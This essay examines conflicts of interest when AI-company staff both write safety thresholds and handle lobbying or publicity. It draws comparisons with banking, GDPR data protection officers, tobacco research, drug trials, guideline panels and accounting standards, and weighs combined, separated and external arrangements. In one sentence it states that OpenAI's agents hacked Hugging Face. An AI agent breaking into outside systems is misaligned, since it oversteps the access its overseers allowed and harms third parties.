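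These are correlations, and a cautious bank might both promote its risk officer and make safer loans. In *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), however, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin found that after large American banks appointed chief risk officers, they bought more of the new and complex derivatives that later caused trouble. The researchers suggest that some risk officers saw their job as helping the bank take profitable risks, and that traders worried less about risk once somebody else was in charge of it. A safety team could likewise make an AI company's engineers worry less about safety.

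None of the three studies tests the ban on dual hatting by itself. A bank could follow the ban and still appoint someone with little influence.

### Data protection officers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires public bodies, and companies that handle personal data in certain risky ways, to appoint a data protection officer. The officer advises the organisation on the law and monitors whether it complies. Under Article 38, the officer must report to the highest level of management, and the organisation may not tell the officer how to do the job or penalise them for doing it. Article 38(6) allows the officer to have other duties, but the organisation must make sure that those duties don't cause a conflict of interest.

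In 2017, European regulators issued guidelines listing posts likely to conflict with the role of data protection officer, including chief executive, finance chief and head of marketing, human resources or IT. Marketing is on the list because its head decides what the company does with customers' data, not because the job involves publicity. A data protection officer who also held that post would be checking their own decisions.

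The EU's Court of Justice adopted the same reasoning in February 2023, in a case about the chip-maker X-FAB Dresden. The company's data protection officer also chaired its works council, the body that employees elect to represent them. The company had dismissed him as data protection officer at the request of the regional regulator, and he sued. The court held that a conflict may exist if the officer's other job leads him or her to determine "the objectives and methods of processing personal data". National courts must decide this case by case, looking at how the organisation works and its internal policies. Germany's Federal Labour Court then ruled that the two posts were incompatible, because a works council decides which personal data it needs from the employer and how to use it.

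Regulators do impose fines for such arrangements. In September 2022 Berlin's data protection authority announced a fine of €525,000 against a subsidiary of an online retail group. The subsidiary's data protection officer was also managing director of two companies that processed data for it, so he was supervising businesses that he ran. The authority had warned the company in 2021, and when it found a year later that nothing had changed, it could impose the fine without showing that any customer had suffered.

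It is much harder to tell whether the rule makes personal data safer. There is no equivalent of a share price to compare with the officer's advice, and an organisation that takes privacy seriously would probably appoint an independent officer anyway.

### The tests applied to an AI employee

Suppose an AI company's employee drafts its safety framework and also lobbies on AI law. The result depends on which regime's test we apply.

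The employee's dual role would probably breach Rule 2241 if we treat lobbying as the equivalent of banking. An analyst may not help to sell the bank's services to a client whose shares the analyst rates, and the employee is selling the company's approach to legislators while writing the rules that are supposed to restrain the company. The rule would also bar the head of lobbying from managing the employee, influencing their pay or approving the draft. Rule 2241 also requires firms to protect analysts from anyone else "who might be biased in their judgment or supervision", which would fit a head of lobbying well enough, even though lobbyists don't bring in fees.

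The same rule lets analysts give interviews and speak at conferences as long as they disclose their conflicts of interest. Under a similar rule, someone who wrote a safety framework could explain it to reporters. Jakob Pachocki's briefing on OpenAI's August changes would be acceptable with a sentence of disclosure, even if he had drafted them.

Rule 2241's procedure for drafts would be especially useful at an AI company. Staff outside the banking department can check the facts in a report, but they can see only extracts that leave out the conclusion, and only after legal or compliance has received the full draft. If the analysts then want to change the rating, they must justify the change in writing and get permission, and the firm must keep the drafts for three years. An AI company that followed this procedure when drafting its thresholds would have a record of who had seen the text before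 it changed.

The Basel test depends on rank, so it would not apply to a junior drafter but would rule out a head of safety who also ran public affairs. It might also rule out some existing arrangements. Jared Kaplan was already Anthropic's chief science officer when he became its Responsible Scaling Officer, and OpenAI has put research and safety under one vice president. At a bank, a supervisor would probably ask why the person responsible for limiting risk also led the work that creates it.

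The employee might well pass the GDPR test. A lobbyist doesn't decide how the company trains or releases its models, so the employee would not be checking their own decisions. The conflict would be clearer if the employee wrote the framework and also judged whether the company had followed it. But the regulators' guidelines give another example, of an outside data protection officer whom the company asks to represent it in court on data protection. That is much closer to lobbying, since the same person advises on the company's duties and argues its side. A regulator who started from that example would object to the employee.

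These comparisons are imperfect because none of the three officers writes the standard they apply. Legislators wrote the GDPR, a bank's board approves the limits on its risks, and investors can judge a stock tip by how much money it makes. But whoever writes a safety framework decides what counts as dangerous. Investors can compare an underwriter's analyst with a dozen others who cover the same share, and wait a year to see who was right. An AI company usually has one framework, and a threshold that is too lenient may look fine for years.

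Most importantly, all three regimes have an enforcer outside the company. FINRA can inspect a bank's research department, bank supervisors can ask why a risk officer left, and a data protection authority can fine a company for giving one person conflicting jobs, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Outside enforcers can be slow. Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for much of 2022, and its supervisors did not prevent its collapse the following March. But without an outside enforcer, an AI company that adopted Rule 2241 word for word as an internal policy could drop it whenever it became inconvenient. The company would be less constrained than the large banks outside the settlement, which kept favouring their clients despite binding rules and an inspector.

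## What do medicine and tobacco show about research and advice tied to publicity?

Medicine resembles the situation at AI companies more closely than finance or data protection does, because panels of doctors write the treatment guidelines that other doctors follow, and some panel members also speak for drug companies. Researchers have compared thousands of medical studies by who paid for them. Lawsuits against drug and tobacco companies have made public the kind of internal memo that AI companies keep private.

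### The tobacco companies' research committee

In the early 1950s several studies linked smoking to lung cancer, and American newspapers and magazines reported them widely. In December 1953 the heads of most of the large tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York with Hill and Knowlton, then the country's most influential public relations firm. The firm doubted that advertising could restore smokers' confidence, because people knew that advertisers were self-interested. Scientists had a reputation for being disinterested. The historian Allan Brandt argues in *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century* that the firm therefore set out to control the science of smoking as well as the news coverage.

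The tobacco companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee on the advice of Hill and Knowlton. The Los Angeles Times (1994) quotes a memo in which the firm recommended putting "research" in the name to establish that the group would sponsor basic science. The companies announced the committee on 4 January 1954 in a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. In the advertisement, *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* (Tobacco Industry Research Committee, 1954), they said there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer. They promised research under a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity", with an advisory board of scientists who had no stake in the industry. They also clearly declared people's health their primary interest, calling it a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business".

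Tobacco executives and publicists ran the committee, according to the findings that the US Department of Justice (2003) proposed in its lawsuit against the companies. The president of American Tobacco was the first chairman. His successor, Timothy Hartnett, started the day after he retired as president of Brown & Williamson. A Hill and Knowlton executive served as secretary, and the firm at first provided the committee's staff and offices. The firm, the companies' research directors and their lawyers helped choose the scientific board. They invited nine scientists, and the two who declined had connections with the National Cancer Institute. The other seven chose one of their members, Clarence Cook Little, as their chairman and then as the committee's scientific director.

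The committee started its publicity before its research. On 14 April 1954 it released a booklet of scientific doubts about the link between smoking and cancer and sent it to more than 170,000 doctors. Its scientific board first met twelve days later.

The companies put about $473 million into the general fund of the committee and its successor, the Council for Tobacco Research, between 1954 and 1999. But most of the money went to studies of how disease develops in general, or of causes other than smoking. Heredity came first in Little's 1959 list of research areas, according to TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. Seltzer, a scientist who had received funding, told the Los Angeles Times in 1994 that the council had supported "all kinds of research", some of it against the companies' interests. He may well be right about individual grants, but the committee had no need to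 falsify a study as long as few of the studies tested whether cigarettes cause cancer.

While directing research on smoking, Little also defended cigarettes in the press. In 1959 Hill and Knowlton found out what the US Surgeon General, the government's chief doctor, would say in an upcoming article on the evidence linking cigarettes to lung cancer. The firm gave reporters a response from Little, who said the evidence was no more conclusive than before.

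People inside the companies were frank about the arrangement. In December 1953, Hartnett had worried about "how to handle significantly negative research results". In 1963, Brown & Williamson's general counsel wrote that the committee "was conceived as a public relations gesture" and had functioned as one, however "undefiled" its scientific board might be. In 1974, Lorillard's research director wrote that the industry had chosen its joint research programmes for public relations, politics and litigation rather than for specific scientific goals.

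The US Department of Justice was not a neutral source, since it wanted $289 billion from the tobacco companies. *United States' Written Direct Examination of Allan M. Brandt, Ph.D* shows that Brandt was its expert witness. But the companies' own staff wrote the memos. In 2006 the judge found that the companies had falsely denied the harm and known of the scientific consensus on lung cancer by January 1964 at the latest. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* reports that a 1998 settlement had already dissolved the council, and that the judge barred the companies from reviving it in another form.

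The tobacco case was much worse than an ordinary dual role, where publicity work may distort an honest attempt to write a good rule. The tobacco companies wanted publicity from the start and paid for research to get it. Recusal or disclosure would not have helped, because the people running the deception would have had to enforce them. Nothing comparable has come out about an AI company, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic publicly warn that their products are dangerous.

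The case is still a useful warning about advisory boards. The committee's board was made up of real scientists, some probably quite independent-minded, but the companies had picked them and mainly wanted their advice on grants. Publicists then used the board's reputation in a newsletter that reached 520,000 people by 1962, more than half of them at medical and dental addresses. An AI company could similarly recruit respected outside experts, consult them only about risks that its models hardly pose, and mention them at every launch.

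### When marketing runs the trial

Large drug companies usually have a medical affairs department, often staffed by doctors and pharmacists, which answers scientific questions and supports outside research, while the marketing department promotes the drugs. Companies separate the two partly for legal reasons. American law forbids them to pay doctors for prescribing drugs to patients on government health programmes, and a research grant can be a disguised payment of this kind. In 2003 the inspector general of the US health department therefore urged manufacturers to separate grant-making from sales and marketing. A sales manager who can award grants has a reason to choose the doctors who prescribe most.

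In Merck's ADVANTAGE trial of the painkiller Vioxx, marketing staff took over the research itself. The official question was whether Vioxx was gentler on the stomach than naproxen, an older painkiller. Hill, Ross and colleagues (2008), in *The ADVANTAGE seeding trial*, studied internal documents that Merck had to hand over in two lawsuits. They concluded that it was a seeding trial, which looks like scientific research but mainly serves to get doctors used to prescribing a new drug.

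Merck's marketing division designed the trial in January 1999, and it began about two months before the US Food and Drug Administration approved Vioxx. According to a summary by NEJM Clinician, 600 doctors enrolled 5,557 patients, or about nine each. One aim, according to Merck's slides, was for these doctors to "gain experience with Vioxx prior to and during the critical launch phase". A trial may need many doctors to recruit patients quickly, so the numbers alone would be weak evidence of a marketing purpose. But after the approval, Merck also tracked how often the doctors in the trial prescribed Vioxx and a competitor, which was irrelevant to the drug's effects on the stomach.

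The marketing division also collected and analysed the data, and Merck concealed its role from the patients, the doctors and the ethics boards that approved the trial. Jeffrey Lisse, the published paper's first author, said that Merck wrote the first draft and sent it to him to edit. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* quotes him and adds that the paper left out some participants' deaths. Asked about one of these deaths, Lisse said he had relied on the heart data that Merck gave him. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004 because of its heart risks.

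Merck disputed the analysis. In a statement reported by the trade magazine MM+M, a head of scientific affairs at the company said that the trial's objectives were scientific and that Hill and colleagues had used a limited selection of documents. He also accused them of purposely blurring the departments of Merck's "USHH organization", including scientific research and marketing. His reply is not entirely reassuring, because by his account both departments belong to the same organisation.

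The critics had a conflict of interest too. Two of the four had been paid consultants for people suing Merck over Vioxx, according to MDedge. Hill and colleagues warned that the documents gave an incomplete picture of one company and might not apply to others.

The equivalent at an AI company would be a press office that chose the safety tests for a system card, ran them and wrote up the results. There is no evidence that any company does this. It is easier to imagine a milder version, in which the safety team runs the tests and someone with launch duties writes the summary.

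### How often sponsors get good news

Lawyers tend to find the worst cases, so ADVANTAGE is weak evidence about drug research in general. A 2012 review by Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, combined 48 studies that had each compared industry-funded research with other research. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* reports that the review found industry-funded research was 1.32 times as likely to have a positive outcome (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 1.44).

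A risk ratio is one group's rate divided by another's. If 50 of every 100 trials without industry funding had positive outcomes, a ratio of 1.32 would mean that 66 of every 100 industry-funded trials did. The confidence interval, which is the range of ratios reasonably compatible with the data, would run from about 61 to 72 trials in 100. Chance is an unlikely explanation because that range excludes 50, which would mean no difference. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that a 2017 update covering 75 studies and more than 8,000 trials found much the same result.

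Some researchers report odds ratios instead of risk ratios, which can make a difference between groups look larger. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry sponsors. The results favoured the sponsor's product in 279 of the 303 trials that industry alone had funded (92%) and in 85 of the 106 with mixed funding (80%). The odds were 279 to 24 in the first group and 85 to 21 in the second, so the odds ratio is 2.9, but the risk ratio is only about 1.15.

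Sponsored trials may produce more favorable results for reasons other than bias. A company will usually pay for a large trial only if the drug did well in smaller ones, so its trials should succeed more often. Studies also don't always find an association between sponsorship and favorable results. Of 11 studies of surgical research, five found one and six did not.

The 2012 review found that industry-funded trials had no greater risk of bias in their methods than other trials. One possible explanation for the difference between the two groups was that the conclusions of industry-funded trials went further than the data justified. If that is right, readers of system cards should worry even when the testing was careful, because bias can enter when someone interprets the results. Writing a safety threshold consists mostly of this kind of interpretation.

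### Doctors who write guidelines and give talks

A clinical guideline is a set of treatment recommendations, such as the blood pressure at which a doctor should prescribe a drug. As with a capability threshold, experts have to choose a cutoff using incomplete evidence, and a company may gain or lose a great deal depending on their choice.

*The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines*, an article critical of the society's methods, quotes a pharmaceutical marketing textbook on the value of finding influential doctors early. Such doctors can run trials, "help draft treatment guidelines" and become speakers who promote the drug once approved. The textbook's author therefore saw writing guidelines and promoting the drug as parts of the same relationship.

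People who write medical guidelines often also do speaking or educational work for companies. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* examined 45 Danish guidelines with 254 authors and found that 135 authors had conflicts of interest. Seventy-seven, about 30% of all 254, had done speaking or educational work for companies. Only one of the 45 guidelines included a statement about conflicts.

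The Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011) proposed rules for such panels:

- Before selection, candidates declare in writing all relevant interests, including intellectual ones such as having published on the question.
- Members explain to the rest of the panel how their conflicts could affect particular recommendations.
- Members sell investments in companies that the guideline could affect, and take no part in those companies' marketing or advisory boards.
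- Members have no conflicts whenever possible. If the panel can't do its work without some conflicted experts, they make up only a minority.
- The chair and any co-chairs have no conflicts.
- Funders play no part in developing the guideline.

The rule on marketing applies most directly to people who both write safety rules and represent the company. It covers unpaid work too, so a doctor who promoted a drug for free would also have to stop before joining the panel. By that standard, an AI company's employee could not draft a threshold while promoting the models that the threshold would restrict.

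The committee recognised that the people who know most about a treatment often have ties to its maker. It suggested that these experts advise the panel or review its drafts without becoming members. Asking them to judge their own impartiality would not work very well. In one survey the committee cites, 7% of guideline developers thought their industry ties had affected their own recommendations, but nearly 20% thought their co-authors' recommendations were open to such influence. The agents in Moore and colleagues' experiments also underestimated their own bias.

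Some of the committee's evidence doesn't involve drug company money. Doctors who perform a procedure tend to consider it appropriate for more conditions than other doctors do, and in five studies, groups from several disciplines generally made more cautious recommendations than groups from one. Surgeons earn money from surgery, but they presumably also believe in it. A threshold written entirely by people whose job is to explain why the company's models are safe might be just as narrow.

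It is less clear whether conflicts change the guidelines themselves. A 2020 review by Nejstgaard and colleagues found a risk ratio of 1.26 for favourable recommendations (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.69), according to *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*. The table shows this result and the Cochrane result in the same terms, assuming for illustration that half of the unconflicted work is favourable.

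| Comparison | Risk ratio | Favourable results per 100, against 50 without the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Studies with industry funding (Cochrane, 2012) | 1.32 | 66 (plausible range 61 to 72) |
| Guidelines with conflicts of interest (2020 review) | 1.26 | 63 (plausible range 47 to 85) |

The two estimates are close, but the one for guidelines is far less certain. Its interval includes 1, so the data are compatible with conflicts making no difference or making favourable recommendations slightly rarer, and just as compatible with a large effect. Someone who already expects money to influence experts could reasonably take 1.26 as the best guess, but the effect is not proven.

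Nearly all of this research is about money. *Conflict of Interest in Clinical Practice Guideline Development* (Norris, Holmer and colleagues, 2011) found 12 studies of conflicts among guideline authors, all of them about financial relationships. The evidence on Danish speakers is also of limited use for judging the effect of public speaking, because companies generally pay for talks and nobody has separated the effect of the fee from the effect of making the case in public. The experiments on self-persuasion and on agents with flat fees are better evidence on this question.

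### Which of these safeguards would suit an AI company?

The easiest medical safeguard for an AI company to copy is the Institute of Medicine's rule that a group's chair have no conflicts of interest. A chair usually decides what the group discusses and when to end the discussion, so one appointment can make a fair amount of difference. The chair of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can also make the group's final decision. Under the Institute's rule, that person could have no press, lobbying or product duties, and could not report to anyone who did.

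Keeping conflicted members in a minority is harder, because every employee of an AI company gains from its launches. Applied strictly, the rule would require a majority of outsiders, who would need access to confidential test results. A company could instead count only public affairs and product duties as conflicts. On a panel of nine, at most four people could then have such duties or report to someone who did. This weaker rule would leave the general commercial pressure in place, but it would stop public affairs staff from outvoting everyone else.

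Medical organisations that require most members of a guideline panel to be free of conflicts often fail to follow that rule. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* found that 25 of the 41 organisations that reported having the rule had produced a guideline in which most panel members disclosed financial ties to drug or device companies. Some may have decided that particular ties didn't count as conflicts. Researchers could find the discrepancy only because the guidelines listed the members and their interests. If an AI company adopted the rule without naming its panel, outsiders couldn't check whether it complied.

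Recusal would need some adaptation for AI companies. The main American heart associations allow up to half of a panel to have industry ties, but those members may not vote on recommendations their ties affect. This works because a heart guideline covers many treatments, so a cardiologist with ties to the maker of one drug can still vote on the others. Someone who promotes an AI company's launches would have to sit out nearly every vote, but could still answer the panel's questions before leaving. If the company recorded who left and before which decision, an outside reviewer could later check whether the draft changed while that person was in the room.

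Published evidence reviews may be the most useful of the four, because they address conclusions that go beyond the data. For its guidelines on blood clots, the American College of Chest Physicians made methodologists without conflicts, such as statisticians, responsible for the final summaries of the evidence and for grading its quality. Specialists with ties to companies could still help write the recommendations.

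At an AI company, testers with no public affairs duties could write a similar summary before anyone drafted the threshold. It would report how often the model broke into the test network, how much human help it had, and how confident the testers were in the result. If the company published the summary with the rule, readers could see, for example, that a model had succeeded in 5 of 20 attempts and that leadership had decided this was not a "significant" risk. Some details would help attackers, so the company would have to leave the methods out of the public version and show the full version only to an outside reviewer.

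## Should the two roles be separated, combined or moved outside the company?

An AI company can let the same people write its safety rules and speak for it, put the two jobs under different managers, or have an outside body write the rules. There are serious arguments for each arrangement, but none of the three would fully remove the conflict of interest.

### Combining them

Outsiders often don't know what a rule means, but the person who wrote it does. When the Midas Project complained about GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI conceded that its framework was ambiguous. Reporters might have found the ambiguity earlier if they could have questioned whoever drafted the wording. Accountants want this kind of access to the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes accounting rules for American companies. Lugo writes in *FASB Chair Hopefuls Face a Conflicts Test Tougher Than Congress* that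 confidence in the rules can weaken when officials repeat scripted talking points instead of explaining their own reasons.

A spokesperson who didn't write the rules may also oversimplify them. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, wrote that the company would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, "as required per our preparedness framework". That is roughly right, but it leaves out leadership's discretion over safeguards and the framework's exception for competition, both of which an author of the rules would at least have known about.

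Working closely with lobbyists might also give safety staff more influence. Dean Ball gave a version of this argument when he joined OpenAI, and Lehane's post offers some support for it. Lehane endorsed four California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and one on AI auditors, and admitted that OpenAI had not backed some of them before. He attributed the change to the recent jump in capabilities, and cited an essay in which the company's chief scientist called for "extreme caution". Lobbyists who rarely spoke to researchers might have taken longer to change their minds. But the legislature had already passed all four bills, and OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face two months earlier, so the lobbyists didn't need researchers to tell them that the politics had changed.

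The last argument for combining the roles is that breaking a public promise draws disapproval. In survey experiments, the political scientist Michael Tomz found that Americans disapproved more of a president who threatened to use force and then backed down than of one who had stayed out from the start. An author who has defended a threshold on television might fight harder to keep it, to avoid similar disapproval. That risk did not stop Anthropic from dropping its best-known promise when it revised its safety framework in February 2026, though the revision did bring some bad press.

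A public promise needs precise wording to work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that delaying a launch would cost a company $60 million, and that the bad publicity from a broken safety promise would cost it $100 million. If the promise is precise, outsiders have a 90% chance of noticing a breach. Breaking it then costs $90 million on average, so the company does better to delay. If the promise is vague and the chance is only 10%, the average cost is $10 million, and the company does better to launch. An author who will also have to answer reporters' questions about the promise has a reason to avoid precise wording.

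Someone who opposes dual roles can accept most of these arguments. Authors can answer questions about a finished rule without running the press briefing for a launch, and safety staff can brief lobbyists without working for them. The benefits come mainly from the two groups talking to each other, which they can do without sharing a manager or giving the public affairs team sign-off.

### Separating them inside the company

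Under a firewall, the people who draft thresholds, their managers and whoever approves the text would have no press, lobbying or launch duties. Public affairs staff would have no say in these people's pay. The authors could still explain the finished rule to reporters and legislators, as stock analysts are allowed to do with their research. Evidence from Wall Street suggests that separation can work when there is a penalty for breaching it.

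A large company can separate the two roles. Anthropic's policy and global affairs team, for example, is big enough to manage without the few people who might help to draft a threshold. A start-up with 30 employees may have only one person who understands both the models and the law. The Basel principles and California's AI law both set lighter requirements for small firms, and a separation rule could have a similar cutoff. In companies below the cutoff, one person could do both jobs as long as somebody outside the company approved any change that made a threshold more lenient.

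Isolation is a more serious drawback. Rule-writers who never hear from public affairs may write something that legislators misread, and executives may stop inviting the rule-writers to meetings. Public affairs staff should probably still comment on drafts, but in writing, so that a reviewer can later see what they asked for.

The hardest objection to answer is that even with separate roles, everyone at the company still reports, eventually, to one chief executive, who can change a rule personally, as Mark Zuckerberg did in the Alex Jones case. A firewall still helps because chief executives don't write every clause. In a combined department, a manager can take an awkward number out of a draft before it reaches the chief executive, who may never learn it was there. With a firewall, the chief executive sees the number and would have to remove it personally, and the board could ask about that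 decision.

Separating the roles works much better if the chief executive can't dismiss the people who write the safety rules. Facebook's privacy compliance officers have that protection, whereas OpenAI's leadership chooses the members of its Safety Advisory Group.

The US Atomic Energy Commission tried to separate regulation from promotion internally, but Congress eventually split it up. A 1954 law had made the commission responsible for both promoting civilian nuclear power and regulating its safety. In 1961 it put its regulatory staff under a director who reported directly to the commissioners, not to the general manager who ran the development programmes. But the five commissioners remained responsible for both functions, much as a chief executive would be. Critics continued to accuse them of going easy on an industry they were trying to build, particularly during long hearings in the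 early 1970s on whether reactors' emergency cooling systems would work. In 1974 Congress passed a law that abolished the commission, moving its regulators to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and most of its development work to a new energy research agency.

At first the split changed less than its supporters had hoped. The new regulator inherited the old one's staff, and the presidential commission on the 1979 Three Mile Island accident found that some of the old promotional outlook had survived. More recent critics complain instead that a regulator with no responsibility for the benefits of nuclear power has little reason to approve anything. In 2024 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its mission statement to say that its regulation should not unnecessarily limit those benefits. An outside body for AI could face both complaints.

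### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

An outside body could bind competing companies at once, which no internal reorganisation can do. Anthropic gave up its firmest promise partly because its rivals were not bound by one. If all the leading companies had to meet the same threshold, none could justify loosening its own by citing the others. Even Lehane wrote that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules", and he wanted democratically accountable standards to replace that system.

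Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an outside body to review AI models on 14 July 2026. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he based it on FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator. The federal government would oversee the body, its board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives, and industry would provide most of the money. At first, companies would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the United States. Anthropic's Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency that could block releases from the first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

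The government's role then ended when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, as Stan (2026) explains in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed the idea, and the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The Information reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* that the three had already begun talks before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and audits.

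On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027, without government oversight. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. It would turn companies' voluntary commitments into specific standards, write rules for reporting incidents, support outside testing before release and set qualifications for auditors. 李 writes that the working group had not decided who could join or whether SAFA should test models itself. According to Stan, the group had not set out any enforcement powers either. Without them, a company could ignore a standard it disliked and accept the bad publicity.

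Hassabis had expected most of the money to come from industry even with the government involved. Without the government, the companies would presumably have to provide nearly all of it.

They had also started looking for people to run SAFA. All three had approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Krishnan had been a venture capitalist and then, until June 2026, a White House adviser on AI. 李 lists others under discussion for senior posts, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano. The working group had not contacted everyone on the list.

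Barnes and Christiano know a lot about testing models, but each would bring a conflict of interest. The OpenAI Foundation cited Christiano's government experience with safety standards when he joined its board. He also sits on the committee that can halt OpenAI's releases, so he would advise on standards for the whole industry while overseeing a company that had to meet them. Barnes's organization, METR, reviews Anthropic's risk reports and might need SAFA's approval as an auditor. Either could deal with the conflict by giving up their other post.

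Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian competitor, accused the large American AI laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He said everyone agreed that AI needed guardrails and that the dispute was "over who writes them". SAFA's first assessments would probably leave out Meta and many open-source developers, but if their models became capable enough, they might later have to follow standards they had no part in writing.

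In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy suggest how such a body could take the industry's money without giving the industry control. They compare companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks and other issuers that paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Under their plan, "no dollar generated by an AI company" would influence the standards. The companies would pay for shared testing equipment, and institutions with a record of serving the public interest would run the evaluations. Each company would commit money and access to its models together for several years, so that it could not quietly withdraw either. This is a better design than SAFA's, but it needs neutral funding, and the government, the obvious source, had just declined to take part.

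Moving the rules outside the company might not free them from the influence of its public affairs department either. OpenAI announced its work on industry standards in Lehane's post, which promised to build "a voluntary effort now, with or without government support". OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says the company had also helped to found the Appia Foundation, which will write specifications for assessing AI systems. Lehane's department has no named role in the Preparedness Framework, so if it negotiated SAFA's standards for OpenAI, the company's lobbyists could have more influence over thresholds than they do now.

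### Accountants who leave their firms

American accounting had a similar conflict of interest. Until 1973, a board of volunteers wrote the rules while keeping their full-time jobs in accounting firms or industry, so they were writing rules for their own clients and employers. The Financial Accounting Standards Board then replaced them with seven full-time members. The SEC Historical Society's *Financial Accounting Standards Board* describes how a separate foundation appoints those members.

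Board members have to cut all ties with their previous employers, according to The Business Professor's *Financial Accounting Standards Board*. Before starting, they may also have to list everything they own and sell shares that could look like a conflict of interest. The chair serves a single seven-year term. The current chair, Richard Jones, spent more than 30 years at Ernst & Young and helped shape the firm's positions on proposed standards, Lugo writes. So the board recruits people who used to argue for one side, but they can't do so while they write the rules.

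The industry has tried to regain control through the foundation. In 1996, after the board issued a statement on stock options, an association of finance executives proposed changes that the SEC saw as an attempt to put companies in charge. SEC chairman Arthur Levitt threatened to withdraw official recognition of the board unless a majority of the foundation's trustees represented the public interest. The foundation gave in by July. SAFA, as planned, would have no government agency that could make such a threat.

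The board's money used to come from sales of publications and from contributions, mostly by accounting firms. Since 2002, companies that issue securities have had to pay a fee, which now covers most of the board's costs, so a company that dislikes a new standard can't stop paying. On its own, SAFA could copy the full-time jobs and the ban on shareholdings, but a compulsory fee would need a law.

People who leave their firms may still think as they did there. In *Towards an Understanding of the Role of Standard Setters in Standard Setting*, Allen and Ramanna (2013) compared 149 draft standards that the FASB proposed between 1973 and 2007 with the careers of the 39 board members and 41 SEC commissioners who served in those years. To avoid relying on their own opinions, they used 908 letters in which the largest auditing firms commented on the drafts.

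They asked whether each draft made accounts more or less "relevant" and "reliable". Suppose a company bought a building for $10 million and estimates that it would now sell for $14 million. The purchase price is more reliable, because anyone can check the invoice. The estimate, known as a fair value, is arguably more relevant to an investor, but it depends on someone's judgement. Board members who had worked in investment banking or investment management tended to propose standards that the auditors considered more relevant and less reliable, partly because they favoured fair values. A career in auditing made no detectable difference to the standards that members proposed.

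The financiers may have learned to value current prices, so this doesn't show that they were serving their old employers. Allen and Ramanna also point out that the finance industry grew during the period and may have gained more influence over appointments. The sample is small, though the main result held when they left out any one person, and they treat the study as a first look.

An AI standards body would have the same difficulty, perhaps more severely, because many of the people who can test a frontier model have worked at one of the companies or might want to. It could at least deliberately choose people with different backgrounds. The FASB also consults investors, company accountants and academics, but some participants complain that it "tends to recycle members" through its advisory groups, according to Lugo's *Early Warning System—or Echo Chamber?*.

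### Loosening a threshold a week before launch

Suppose the company in the earlier example had published the precise draft of its hacking threshold, under which 3 break-ins in 20 attempts delay a launch unless the safeguards stop 99% of attempts. A week before the launch, the new model has broken in 5 times and the safeguards fall short of 99%. The head of product wants to raise the threshold from 3 break-ins to 6. The argument for this is respectable, since the test network has no human defenders and the test may exaggerate the danger. But the change is large, because a model that breaks in 25% of the time in the long run would reach 3 break-ins in about 91% of such tests and 6 in only about 38%.

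| | Combined roles | Separated roles | Outside body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts the change | The employee preparing the launch briefing | A safety researcher with no launch duties | The body's own staff |
| Who comments | Product and press staff, in the shared draft | Product and press staff, in signed notes | Anyone, including rivals, in public letters |
| Who decides | The chief executive | The chief executive, after advice from a chair with no public affairs duties; a board committee can halt the launch | The body's board, by vote |
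| Who records dissent | Nobody in particular | The chair, who sends it to the board committee | The board, which publishes it with the standard |
| Who speaks | The employee who drafted it | The researcher on the tests, the chief executive on the decision | The body's chair on the threshold, the company on its launch |

If one employee holds both roles, the company could finish by Thursday. That employee has spent the week collecting reasons why the model is safe, so the point about human defenders will seem obvious to them. They will also explain the new threshold well, and reporters may never hear that a colleague objected.

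A company that separates the roles could still reach the same decision in the same week, because the chief executive still makes it. But the researcher might refuse to recommend the change, and the chief executive would then have to overrule that advice, knowing the board committee would read it before the launch. The researcher should not have to defend the result in public, because someone who loses an argument and then has to present the other side will either present it badly or, judging by the debating experiments, start to believe it.

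If an outside body set the threshold, the company could only ask for a change, and the launch would have to wait for better safeguards or a vote. The vote might take months. Rivals could oppose the change to delay a competitor, or support it because their own next models would need it too. Thresholds sometimes turn out to be wrong, so the body would probably need an emergency procedure. But if the companies funded a small committee that could grant a waiver within a week, the head of product would take the same request to that committee.
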